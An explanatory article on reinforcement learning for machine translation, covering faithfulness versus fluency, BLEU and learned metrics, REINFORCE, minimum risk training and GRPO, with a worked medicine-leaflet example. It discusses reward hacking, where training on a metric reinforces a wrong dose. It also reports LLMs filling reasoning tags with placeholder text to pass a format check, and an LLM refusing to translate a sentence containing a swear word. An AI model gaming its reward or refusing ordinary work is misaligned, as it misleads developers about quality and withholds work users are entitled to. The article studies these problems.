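# Reinforcement learning for accurate machine translation, and the risk of optimising a proxy for faithfulness

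## What accuracy means in translation and how it is scored

Machine translation is the automatic conversion of text from one language into another. Most current systems are neural networks trained on large collections of sentences paired with human translations. Many of the newest are large language models (LLMs), general-purpose text generators that translate on instruction. Developers normally train these networks to reproduce the human translations word by word. In reinforcement learning, the network instead writes a complete translation, a scoring program gives it a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring translations more likely. It matters what the reward measures, because a translation can read well, and even look much like a human one, while its content differs from that of the original.

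Take the German instruction "Nehmen Sie täglich 15 mg, nicht mit Alkohol", which might stand in a medicine leaflet, and four English candidates for it:

- A: "Take 15 mg daily, not with alcohol"
- B: "Take 50 mg daily, not with alcohol"
- C: "Take 15 mg daily"
- D: "Store the tablets in a dry place"

All four are natural English, but only A conveys the content of the German. B more than triples the dose, C omits the warning about alcohol, and D is unrelated to the source, though it could appear in the same leaflet.

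### Faithfulness, fluency and truth

Faithfulness, also called "accuracy" or "adequacy", is the degree to which a translation conveys all of the source's content and nothing else. Fluency is how natural and grammatical the translation is, regardless of the source. Evaluators have long distinguished the two. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) trace the distinction to the 1966 report of ALPAC, an American advisory committee, which rated machine translations for "fidelity" and "intelligibility".

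Translation systems often rank differently on adequacy and fluency. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) used human error annotations from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, whose competitions supply much of the field's test data. They scored every competing system separately for adequacy and fluency. The two scores ranked the systems in a different order in 26 to 33% of system pairs, depending on the language pair and the year.

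Faithfulness is also separate from truth. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes factual consistency (agreement with the input text) from factual correctness (agreement with the world). Translation requires factual consistency. If the leaflet has a misprint and the right dose is 5 mg, A is still the faithful translation, and silently correcting the dose would be unfaithful.

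Additions that happen to be true are errors for the same reason. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) report a case from their work at the translation company Language Weaver, where the Dutch translation of an English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" inserted "North Korea's". The guess may well have been right, but the source sentence named no country. They concede that erroneous and acceptable additions are not sharply separated, since spelling out an acronym also adds words and can be a correct translation.

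### The kinds of error

Freitag and colleagues gave their annotators short definitions that work for most purposes. An addition is information in the translation that the source does not contain. An omission is source content missing from the translation. A mistranslation is a passage that does not accurately represent the source. C contains an omission, and B contains a mistranslation. "Take 15 mg daily with water, not with alcohol" would contain an addition, even if the advice is sensible.

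D is a hallucination, a fluent translation whose content is partly or wholly unrelated to the source. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, define hallucinations by their detachment from the source. In one of their German–English cases, a sentence about moving into the rooms and opening the windows to the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful", which they class as fully detached. In another, a complaint about the price of bus and metro tickets in Stockholm became a sentence about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm, which they class as strongly detached because it kept the city. They also count oscillatory output, in which the model repeats words or phrases over and over. They exclude omissions and wrong names or dates, because the model has at least attempted to translate part of the source.

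Hallucinations can be hard to tell from mistranslations, but *HalOmi* (2023), a hand-annotated collection of hallucinations and omissions, gives a usable test. For each suspicious word, the annotator considers whether some source word belongs to the same category of meaning, whether the two are semantically connected, and whether any reasonable theory links them. If all three answers are no, the word is a hallucination. The 50 in candidate B appears where the source also has a number, so B is a mistranslation, though for a patient it is surely the worst of the four.

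Hallucinations are rare in ordinary conditions. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) describes them as substantially rarer in translation than in tasks such as summarisation. To find examples, Guerreiro and colleagues selected 3,415 of about 1.3 million translations, mostly ones that a detection method had flagged as suspicious. Even in this selection, professional translators judged 60% of the translations correct and only 294 to be hallucinations.

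LLMs also fail in other ways. Vasileva and Sim found that they refused to translate a sentence containing a swear word, and that one reply explained that "1/3" needs no translation into Japanese. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) accordingly widens "hallucination" to cover any failure to follow the translation instruction, including refusals and output in the wrong language. The narrower sense is more useful here because wrong-language output is a different kind of error and has its own name.

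Off-target output is text in a language other than the one requested, including a plain copy of the source. *Improving Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation and Zero-Shot Translation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2020) identified it as the major source of poor results on "zero-shot" directions, which are language pairs absent from the training data. *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2023) measured it on 90 such directions, using a model whose training data always had English on one side. On average, 29% of the translations were in the wrong language. Of these, 77% were in English and 15% copied the input. Off-target output can preserve the meaning completely and still fail as a translation, as when a system asked for English returns a German sentence unchanged.

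### What likelihood training rewards

A translation network writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the source and the tokens written so far. The probability of a whole translation y of a source x is the product of these:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

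Maximum likelihood training adjusts the network to maximise this product for the human translations in the data. In practice, it minimises the sum of −log P over all the tokens, and at each step it supplies the network with the preceding tokens from the human translation.

Suppose the human translation is A and the network gives "15" a probability of 0.4 at the second step. (These probabilities are invented.) The loss at that step is −log 0.4, about 0.92. It is the same whether the network assigns the other 0.6 to "50" or to a harmless alternative such as "fifteen". The total loss adds one term per step, with the dose weighted the same as a comma.

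The formula can favour omissions. A and C share their first four tokens, so they differ only in what follows "daily". Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.15 to ending the sentence there and 0.8 to the comma, and after the comma gives 0.5 to "not", 0.6 to "with" and 0.6 to "alcohol". The 0.5 may be low only because "never" and "avoid" could also begin the warning, and they take some of the probability. The continuation then has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144, even if the network is certain to stop after "alcohol". This is less than 0.15, so C is more probable than A, although the network gave the comma over five times the probability of stopping after "daily".

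Kong, Tu and colleagues (2018) argue in *Neural Machine Translation with Adequacy-Oriented Learning* that likelihood favours fluency over adequacy and does not measure how completely a translation conveys the source information. They give the example of a Chinese news sentence about a 26-year-old driver who was trapped in his car and rescued by firemen. The system's English translation omitted the rescue. Likelihood does depend on the source, since x appears in every factor, and a well-trained network will usually put most of its probability on the right dose. But the training objective contains no term for whether each part of the source has been conveyed.

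A second weakness is exposure bias. The model is trained to predict each word from the correct preceding words, but when translating it continues from its own earlier words, so training never requires it to continue from its own mistakes. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, studied the consequences in a German–English model trained on medical text. They gave it sentences from other domains and compared the probabilities it assigned, step by step, to the correct translation and to random medical sentences of the same length. The correct translation had a clear advantage only in the first few steps, after which the probabilities were similar. Once such a model has written "Store the", for example, it can easily continue with "tablets in a dry place", whatever the German was. On medical input the correct opening words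 had a much larger lead, which makes a wrong start less likely. How much exposure bias matters in general is disputed, and Wang and Sennrich conclude that it varies substantially with the dataset.

### Automatic scores

Scoring the whole translation avoids the word-by-word accounting, provided the score is good. The oldest automatic scores still in wide use count overlap with a reference, a translation by a human. *Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced the best known of them. BLEU computes what share of the candidate's single words, and of its runs of two, three and usually four words, also occur in the reference, then combines the four shares into one number. Because a very short candidate could score well on shares alone, a brevity penalty lowers its score. Single-word matches are meant to capture adequacy, and the longer runs fluency (Papineni, 2002).

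The table below shows the calculations, with A as the reference and the comma counted as a token. The third row is an extra translation that is correct but worded slightly differently.

| Translation | Matching runs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 tokens | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8/8, 7/7, 6/6, 5/5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B (50 mg) | 7/8, 5/7, 4/6, 3/5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| "Take 15 mg daily, never with alcohol" | 7/8, 5/7, 3/6, 2/5 | 1 | 0.59 |
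| C | 4/4, 3/3, 2/2, 1/1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| D | none | 0.87 | 0 |

B and the harmless paraphrase each differ from A in one token of eight. The paraphrase scores lower than B only because its changed word is nearer the middle of the sentence and so breaks more of the longer runs. A gets full marks only because its wording matches the reference. Against "Take 15 mg once a day and avoid alcohol", A matches four of its eight tokens and B three, so the translator's choice of phrase lowers A's score far more than the wrong dose lowers B's. BLEU also pools its counts over a whole test set, so in a thousand sentences of this length, one wrong dose changes one token in 8,000.

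ChrF compares runs of characters instead of words, so it penalises different word endings less. This doesn't help it detect the difference in dose. A and B have 28 characters each, excluding spaces, and 27 of B's occur in A, since 15 and 50 share the digit 5.

Learned metrics, such as COMET, BLEURT and MetricX, are neural networks trained on human ratings to score translations. They can treat "never with alcohol" and "not with alcohol" as equivalent, but whether a changed digit lowers the score depends on what the network learned from its training data. Quality estimation (QE) means scoring a translation against its source, without a human reference, and COMET and MetricX both have versions that do this. QE is useful for reinforcement learning because any German text can then serve as training material.

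Shayegh and colleagues tested how well such scores track the human annotations. Where one system was better on both adequacy and fluency, the 2022 version of COMET ranked the pair correctly 90% of the time and MetricX-24 94%, against 74% for BLEU. Where one system was more adequate and the other more fluent, COMET scored the more adequate one higher in 67% of pairs and BLEU in 71%. The common metrics therefore tend to favour accuracy. However, these results compare whole systems using scores averaged over many translations, and a metric that ranks systems well can still miss an error in a single sentence, such as a wrong dose.

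A metric can also be used to choose among finished translations. In Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, the system samples several translations, scores each one with the metric using the others as references, and outputs the one with the highest average score. If the samples were the four candidates and the metric were BLEU, the system would choose A, because B and C each resemble A more than they resemble each other. If most of the samples contained 50 mg, it would probably choose B.

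### Human scores

Researchers judge all these metrics against human evaluation, which takes several forms. In direct assessment, a rater scores each translation from 0 to 100. WMT adopted this as its official method in 2017, with an emphasis on adequacy, and used researchers and crowd workers as raters to limit costs.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) takes more work, because annotators mark each error in the text and give it a category, such as accuracy or fluency, and a severity. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators do this with the whole document in view, then assigned penalties of 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for minor punctuation. A translation unrelated to its source gets a single "non-translation" mark and 25 points. On that scale A gets 0 points, D gets 25, and B and C get 5 each, assuming that annotators call both errors major. A threefold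 overdose thus gets the same penalty as any other major error. Other versions of MQM, including the one in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), add a "critical" severity, which the survey *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs* (2024) gives a weight of 10. Freitag and colleagues left out this severity because what counts as critical depends on how the text will be used.

The scoring method can change how translations rank. When Freitag and colleagues re-annotated English–German output from WMT 2020, one of the three human translations rose from last of ten under WMT's own ratings to third, behind the other two human translations. The best machine system averaged 2.02 penalty points per segment, 1.40 of them for accuracy. Error span annotation (ESA) is a newer and cheaper compromise. Raters mark the faulty passages and their severity, but not a detailed category, and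 then give an overall score from 0 to 100.

These evaluations are too expensive to guide training directly. According to the MQM guidelines that Freitag and colleagues summarise, annotation costs roughly one US dollar per segment with three annotators, so scoring a million translations during training would cost about a million dollars. Developers therefore use a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the quality they want, which in practice is an automatic metric. The danger is overoptimisation, which many papers call reward hacking, where further training raises the reward while the quality developers want falls. With BLEU as the reward and A as the reference, a model that switched from "never with alcohol" to 50 mg would raise its reward by 0.12.

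## How a score for a whole sentence changes a translation model

In each step of reinforcement learning, the model translates a source sentence several times, choosing each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so the translations differ. Once each translation has a reward score, training slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring translations more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

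Training with a sentence-level score differs from likelihood training in two ways. The model trains on its own output, which avoids exposure bias, and the score depends on the complete translation. An improvement may come from either change.

### Expected reward and REINFORCE

Let θ stand for the network's parameters and r(y) for the reward of a translation y. The goal is to maximise the expected reward, which is the average reward of the translations the model would produce for a source x:

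J(θ) = Σ P(y | x) × r(y)

The sum runs over every possible translation, and no computer can go through them all. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different sequences of 20 words. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets round this by estimating from samples how to change the parameters. Let ∇ stand for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest. Since ∇P = P × ∇log P,

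∇J(θ) = Σ P(y | x) × r(y) × ∇log P(y | x)

The gradient of the expected reward is the average of r(y) × ∇log P(y | x) over the model's own translations. The program can estimate it by sampling one translation, then adjust the model's parameters to make that translation more probable, scaling the adjustment by the reward. Likelihood training makes the same kind of adjustment for the human translation. The formula doesn't use the derivative of r, so r can be any scoring program, including BLEU, which only counts matches.

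Suppose a learned metric gives the four candidate translations of the leaflet sentence these invented rewards: 0.88 for A; 0.90 for B, which has the wrong dose; 0.80 for C, which omits the warning; and 0.30 for D, which is unrelated. All four are positive, so a step based on any one sample makes that sample more probable, even if it is D. Over many samples D still becomes less probable, because the probabilities must sum to one and the steps towards the other translations are larger. But individual steps often go the wrong way, which makes training noisy.

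Subtracting a baseline b from the reward reduces the noise:

∇J(θ) = average of (r(y) − b) × ∇log P(y | x)

When b is 0.72, the average of the four rewards, a sample of D has a weight of −0.42, so the update makes D less probable. Subtracting any b chosen in advance leaves the average step unchanged, because the average of ∇log P over the model's translations is zero. That average equals Σ ∇P, and the probabilities always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero.

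### The first results with BLEU as the reward

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied REINFORCE to translation, summarisation and image captioning. They could not get it to work from an untrained network, which chooses almost at random among some 10,000 words at each step and so hardly ever produces anything worth rewarding. Their method, MIXER, starts with likelihood training, then applies REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each sentence and keeps likelihood training for the rest. Later stages extend REINFORCE towards the start of the sentence until it covers every word.

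The training data were about 153,000 German–English sentence pairs from TED talk subtitles. MIXER raised BLEU (on a scale of 0 to 100) from 17.74 to 20.73 when the system took the most probable word at each step. A comparison method reached 20.12 without a sentence-level reward, so most of the gain on this test did not need one. During training, that method sometimes fed the model its own previous word but kept the words of the human translation as targets.

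The gains were also specific to the score used as the reward. In summarisation, BLEU was 8.16 with likelihood training and 9.32 with MIXER when BLEU was the reward. When the reward was ROUGE, another overlap score, BLEU fell to 5.80.

### Minimum risk training

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, approached the same goal through a loss Δ(y), such as the negative of the BLEU score. Minimum risk training (MRT) lowers the expected loss, or "risk". For each source sentence they sampled 100 translations, removed duplicates, added the human translation, and treated this set S as if it contained every possible translation:

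R(θ) = Σ Q(y | x) × Δ(y), summed over the translations in S

Q(y | x) = P(y | x)^α / Σ P(y′ | x)^α, with the lower sum also over S

The division makes the weights Q sum to one within the set. The exponent α controls their sharpness. At α = 0 all candidates count equally, and at α = 1 they keep the proportions the model gave them. A sentence's probability is a product of many factors, so one candidate can easily be 10,000 times as probable as another, and at α = 1 a few could take almost all the weight. Shen and colleagues chose α = 0.005, which at that ratio gives the more probable candidate only about 5% more weight. BLEU fell sharply at α = 0.1 and was also lower at 0.0001.

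Differentiating the risk shows how the method relates to REINFORCE:

∇R(θ) = α × Σ Q(y | x) × (Δ(y) − R(θ)) × ∇log P(y | x)

Training lowers R, so it raises the probability of every candidate whose loss is below the set's weighted average, which serves as the baseline.

On Chinese–English test sets, MRT raised BLEU by up to 7.2 points over likelihood training. The gains were 1.4 points for English–French and 1.6 for English–German. Shen and colleagues suggest that Chinese–English gained more because it had four human references per sentence instead of one, and because the two languages differ more.

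Two people also compared the two systems' Chinese–English translations of 100 sentences, without knowing which system had produced which. One preferred the MRT translation for 54% of the sentences and the likelihood-trained system's for 22%. The other's figures were 53% and 25%. The rest were ties. This is evidence that readers noticed the improvement, but the sample is small, and the evaluators judged which translation was better overall rather than which was more accurate.

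In one published example that concerns accuracy, the source sentence lists the members of an American delegation, including two Senate foreign policy assistants. The likelihood-trained system wrote "a chinese foreign office assistant policy assistant", omitting both the number and the Senate, while the MRT system included them. On long inputs, however, both systems produced much shorter translations than an older phrase-based system. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained no sentence over 50 words. The brevity penalty in the reward evidently did not solve the problem.

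### Critics and larger models

Translating a sentence involves choosing dozens of tokens, and REINFORCE uses one score for all of them. Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, trained a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each possible next token. This value is the translation's expected score if the model writes that token and then samples the rest. The critic is given the human translation, which is possible because the critic is needed only during training. The translation model, or actor, then shifts probability towards the tokens with the highest estimated values.

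The critic's estimates are less noisy than single samples, but they can be systematically wrong. The critic sometimes gave very high values to tokens that the actor almost never wrote, and Bahdanau and colleagues had to add a penalty to prevent this. On English–French, with more than 12 million sentence pairs, combining actor-critic and likelihood training raised BLEU from 29.33 to 30.85 when the system took the most probable word at each step. With beam search, which keeps several partial translations and extends the best, BLEU rose only from 30.71 to 31.13. On the TED data, plain REINFORCE with the critic as its baseline did about as well as the full method or slightly better.

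These experiments used recurrent networks, which the stronger Transformer design soon replaced. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) repeated them with Transformers and up to 24 million sentence pairs, running each setting at least five times. The table shows their BLEU scores.

| Training | English–German | English–Chinese | Chinese–English |
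|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
| Then REINFORCE | 27.23 | 34.47 | 24.72 |
| Then REINFORCE mixed with likelihood | 27.48 | 34.63 | 25.04 |

The best mixture of the likelihood and reinforcement objectives gave likelihood a weight of 0.3. Google had already combined the two in its 2016 system. Random sampling worked better than beam search as a source of translations to score, probably because beam search returns near-copies of one sentence. A learned baseline, meant to reduce noise, made no difference. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model already concentrated its probability on a few translations, so the samples varied little. If so, the baseline had less noise to remove, but the model also had less to learn from, since reinforcement can only strengthen translations that the model samples.

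The gains from reinforcement learning are all below one point. Adding Chinese and English sentences, each paired with a machine translation, helped more. It raised the Chinese–English score to 26.13 with likelihood training alone, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 26.73.

### Group relative policy optimization

*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for training language models on mathematical problems. GRPO needs no critic, which would typically be about as large as the model itself. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this reduces the sets of weights in memory from three to two. As *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes it, the model produces a group of G outputs for each input, and the advantage of output i is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

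Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in the output gets this same advantage. Training then maximises the following quantity, averaged over the tokens of each output and then over the outputs:

min(ρ × Aᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − β × KL

Here ρ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced the sample. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, the objective stops increasing once the probability of a token from a good translation has risen by 20%, or that of a token from a bad translation has fallen by 20%. This limits how far one batch of samples can move the model. Clipping has no effect on the first update from a batch, because ρ is then exactly 1. That update is a REINFORCE step with the group's average as the baseline, rescaled by the standard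 deviation.

The KL term penalises drift from a reference model, usually the starting model. If q is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its current probability, the penalty is q − log q − 1, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If the starting model gave "15" a probability of 0.4 and the current one gives it 0.2, q is 2 and the penalty is 0.31. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.04. Some later work drops the penalty, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which also concerns mathematics and uses a rule to check each answer. Drift is presumably less dangerous with such a rule than with a metric that only approximates accuracy.

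If the four leaflet translations form a group, their invented rewards above have a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of about 0.245.

| Translation | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.88 | +0.16 | +0.65 |
| B (50 mg) | 0.90 | +0.18 | +0.73 |
| C (no warning about alcohol) | 0.80 | +0.08 | +0.33 |
| D (unrelated) | 0.30 | −0.42 | −1.71 |

The update sharply lowers the probability of the hallucination (D), as it should. But it reinforces the translation with the wrong dose more than the correct one, because the metric scored the wrong one slightly higher. It also reinforces the translation with the omission, because D's low score brings the average below that translation's score.

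Without D in the group, the mean would be 0.86 and the advantages +0.46 for A, +0.93 for B and −1.39 for C. The omission would then get a negative advantage, although its score is the same. The gap between the advantages of A and B would grow from 0.08 to 0.46, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would be much smaller. As a model improves and its worst outputs become rare, small differences in score between good translations, including those caused by the metric's mistakes, have more effect on training.

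### One score for every word

In B, "50" gets an advantage of +0.73, and so do the correct words "not", "with" and "alcohol". The score of 0.90 does not show which word raised it or which word should have lowered it. In D, the update makes every word less probable in that context, although the words are wrong only in relation to the source. Wu and colleagues describe the same limitation in REINFORCE, where the model updates every token with the same reward "without distinction".

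The model can learn this only by comparing translations. A and B differ only in the token for the dose, so any difference between their rewards must come from that token. If both translations came up often and the metric reliably scored A higher, the model would eventually learn to write 15. In practice, samples differ in many places, and the effect of one wrong number is hard to separate from the effects of word order and phrasing.

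Here the comparison favours the wrong translation, because the metric scores B highest. In this particular group C also contains "15", so the correct dose has support from two translations and may even gain on "50" in this step, but only by chance. Among these four translations, the expected reward is highest when the model always writes B, so long training leads it to do that. Rewards for individual tokens would not fix this by themselves. They are useful only if their source can recognise the error, and a critic that learned to predict this metric would assign "50" a higher value than "15".

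### Current practice with language models

In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a family of openly available LLMs. They used only 13,130 sentence pairs, half English to Chinese and half Chinese to English. They prompted the model to write its reasoning and then the translation, each between its own pair of tags. An output that broke this format got a reward of −3, and any other output got 1 plus a metric score. They tried BLEU, COMETKiwi (the quality estimation version of COMET) and the sum of the two as the metric score.

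Training used eight sampled outputs per sentence, with ε at 0.2 and β at 0, so no penalty kept the model near its starting point. In a separate test with β at 0.01, the penalty limited output length but made little difference to the gains in quality scores.

The format rule can have the same effect as D in the worked example. If seven outputs in a group of eight score about 1.7 and one breaks the format, the malformed output gets an advantage of about −2.6 and the others get about +0.4 each, including any that omit part of the source. So early in training the model mostly learns to use the tags, as Feng and colleagues intended.

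The next table gives the English–Chinese results of the 7-billion-parameter model on the WMT 2024 test set. XCOMET, a learned metric that also uses the reference translation, was not part of any reward.

| Metric used as reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| Both | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

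Each metric rose the most, or nearly the most, when it was part of the reward. Training on COMETKiwi lowered BLEU by eight points, to well below its starting value. In Chinese-to-English translation, training on BLEU lowered COMETKiwi from 68.27 to 65.35 and XCOMET from 84.99 to 82.12.

Feng and colleagues interpret this as a difference of style, in which BLEU encourages literal translations close to the reference and COMETKiwi encourages faithful ones in freer wording. This is plausible, since BLEU gives harmless paraphrases lower scores, and the rise in XCOMET supports it. But XCOMET and COMETKiwi were both trained on human ratings and may miss the same errors. Only human readers could settle whether the freer translations were also more accurate, and Feng, Ranzato, Bahdanau, Wu and their colleagues did not use human readers in their studies.

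Reinforcement learning gave higher XCOMET scores than likelihood training on the same sentence pairs. The scores were 76.36 with written reasoning and 76.03 without it, compared with 74.29 for likelihood training. The reasoning therefore contributed little on this test. Models from two other families, LLaMA and Tower, often filled the reasoning tags with placeholder text, which still satisfied the format rule.

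## Whether the reward or the sampling reduces hallucination

If a gain in faithfulness comes from the score, a more accurate score should bring further gains. If it comes from training on the model's own output, even a crude score may be enough, and so may methods that use no score and need less compute.

### Fewer hallucinations outside the training domain

The most direct evidence comes from Wang and Sennrich, who had people count hallucinations with and without minimum risk training (MRT). They continued training their German–English medical models on medical text with MRT, sampling four translations per sentence. The loss was 1 minus smoothed BLEU, a version of BLEU adapted to single sentences. They then tested the models on IT texts, laws, the Koran and subtitles.

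Two native speakers of German rated each translation's fluency and adequacy on three-point scales. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but its content was unrelated to the source. The raters judged 500 out-of-domain translations per system at beam size 4 and 200 per system at sizes 1 and 50, where beam size is the number of partial translations that beam search keeps. The table shows the share of hallucinations. Label smoothing, a common variant of likelihood training, trains the model to give the correct word slightly less than full probability.

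| Beam size | Likelihood, no label smoothing | Then MRT | Likelihood, label smoothing | Then MRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 24% | 27% | 24% |
| 4 | 35% | 29% | 33% | 26% |
| 50 | 37% | 33% | 39% | 32% |

Both reductions at beam size 4 are statistically significant. The differences at sizes 1 and 50 are 6 to 14 translations in 200 and could each be due to chance, but hallucination fell in all six comparisons. On medical text the likelihood-trained models hallucinated in only 2% and 1% of cases, which left little to reduce, and the raters did not judge the MRT models there.

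Part of the reduction comes from less fluent English rather than better accuracy. For "So höre nicht auf die Ableugner" ("So do not listen to the deniers"), the likelihood-trained model wrote "Do not drive or use machines", a typical sentence from a medicine leaflet. The MRT model wrote "Do not apply to dleugner". The raters found this inadequate too, but it was not fluent enough to count as a hallucination. Wang and Sennrich reasonably prefer it because it at least tries to translate the source and a reader can see that something is wrong. In other cases the content improved. The likelihood-trained model translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it", while the MRT model wrote "We have found it".

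Before MRT, the model gave correct translations clearly higher probabilities than random medical sentences, or "distractors", only in the first few steps. A small beam discards an unlikely opening early, but a large one may keep it long enough for later steps to make up the difference. MRT raised the probabilities of both kinds of sentence at later steps, but more for correct translations. This makes a hallucination slightly less probable relative to the correct translation at every step, which may be why larger beams did less harm after MRT. With label smoothing, going from a beam of 1 to a beam of 50 increased hallucinations by 44% before MRT and by 33% after it.

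Wang and Sennrich attribute the improvement to reduced exposure bias, but the reward could also explain it. The reward was BLEU, which has no separate term for accuracy but still strongly discourages hallucination, because it gives a complete hallucination a score near zero. The experiment had no control that kept the sampling while removing the information in the reward.

A constant reward would not provide that control in MRT, because if every candidate has the same loss, each loss equals the set's average and the update is zero. Sampling therefore teaches the model nothing by itself in MRT. It supplies situations that likelihood training never presents, and the reward determines what the model learns from them. Suppose two samples for the leaflet sentence begin "Store the tablets", and one continues "in a dry place" and the other "not with alcohol". The second shares more words with the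 correct translation and gets a higher BLEU score, so the model learns to return to the source after a wrong start.

### Reliance on the source

*Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) tested whether MRT makes a model depend more on the source. The method starts with the network's score for its preferred next word and works backwards through the layers. At each layer it divides the score among the inputs in proportion to their contributions, keeping the total constant. The source words and the preceding words of the translation receive shares that sum to one.

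One study gave English–French models the openings of unrelated French sentences to imitate a wrong start to a translation. In a likelihood-trained model, even one unrelated word sharply reduced the source sentence's share of influence on the prediction at every later position. The model trained with minimum risk training (MRT) kept the highest source share of the models compared, and it drew on fewer source words at a time.

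They also tried word dropout, ordinary likelihood training with 10% of the words replaced at random. When they replaced words in the preceding translation, the source's share rose, though less than with MRT when the opening was unrelated. Word dropout uses no reward and no samples from the model, so training with wrong preceding words is enough to make a model rely more on the source. MRT's larger effect could come from the reward or from more realistic mistakes, and the comparison cannot separate them.

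Greater reliance on the source should make hallucination less likely, but it does not guarantee accuracy. A model that translates "15 mg" as "50 mg" is also using the source. Voita and colleagues did not count hallucinations in their models' output.

### Misaligned training data

Faulty training pairs can also teach a model to ignore its source. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Addressing Exposure Bias With Document Minimum Risk Training*, adapted models to abstracts from Medline, a database of medical literature. English abstracts of foreign articles often include the article's title in square brackets, but the paired German text has no title. In one pair, the English is a title about nurses' conflicts of interest and the word "Background", while the German is the word for "background" and then a sentence about industry courting nurses.

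Given an English title about work-related strain and sleep, the likelihood-trained model wrote only "Zusammenfassung" ("Summary"), while the MRT model translated the title into German. For a title about the effectiveness of compression garments in elite canoeists, the likelihood-trained model left out the garments. The MRT model included them but wrongly added that the study "led to" their effectiveness.

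The reward on the faulty pairs probably did not teach the model to translate titles, because the German reference lacks the title and BLEU therefore favours leaving it out. Sampling is a more likely explanation. Likelihood training directly reinforces the unsupported German sentence, whereas MRT can reinforce only what the model samples, and the model would almost never sample that sentence. On well-aligned pairs, BLEU still favours complete translations.

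Saunders and Byrne also tried removing the pairs with bracketed titles, about 4% of the data. With likelihood training, this lowered English-to-German validation BLEU from 32.2 to 31.8, while MRT on all the data reached 33.0. For German to English, removing the pairs helped both methods. BLEU is a weak test of the problem because it does not penalise a translation for omitting the title when the reference also lacks it. The evidence on hallucination is therefore limited to the examples.

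### The argument that the reward matters little

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that the gains had little to do with the reward. They first proved that MRT does not maximise the expected reward, because it treats a small sample of translations as the full set. Their counterexample has three possible outputs, whose probabilities depend on one parameter θ between 0 and 0.5.

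| Output | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | θ | 1 |
| b | 2θ² | 0 |
| c | 1 − θ − 2θ² | 0.5 |

The expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5θ − θ², which is highest at θ = 0.25. MRT with two samples per step settles at about θ = 0.295. When the samples are a and c, raising θ shifts weight from c to a and appears only to increase the reward, because the set leaves out b, a worthless output that also becomes more likely. In this example, the expected reward at MRT's solution is 0.5605, only slightly below the maximum of 0.5625. The proof shows that MRT lacks a theoretical guarantee, but it doesn't show that MRT works badly.

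Their second argument concerns words to which the model assigns low probability. Training can reinforce a word only after the model samples it, and a trained translation model mostly samples its few most probable words. Choshen and colleagues simulated a single choice among 30,715 tokens, with starting probabilities from a real Transformer. The reward was 2 for the correct token, 1 for the ten tokens that were initially most probable, and 0 for all others.

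Even with a learning rate about a thousand times the usual one, REINFORCE made the correct token the most probable within 100,000 steps only if that token started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose in a million steps. In the real translation system, when the top choice was wrong, the correct token was in fourth place or lower about half the time. If "15" is far down the list after "Take", training may take impractically long to raise it to the top, even with a perfect reward.

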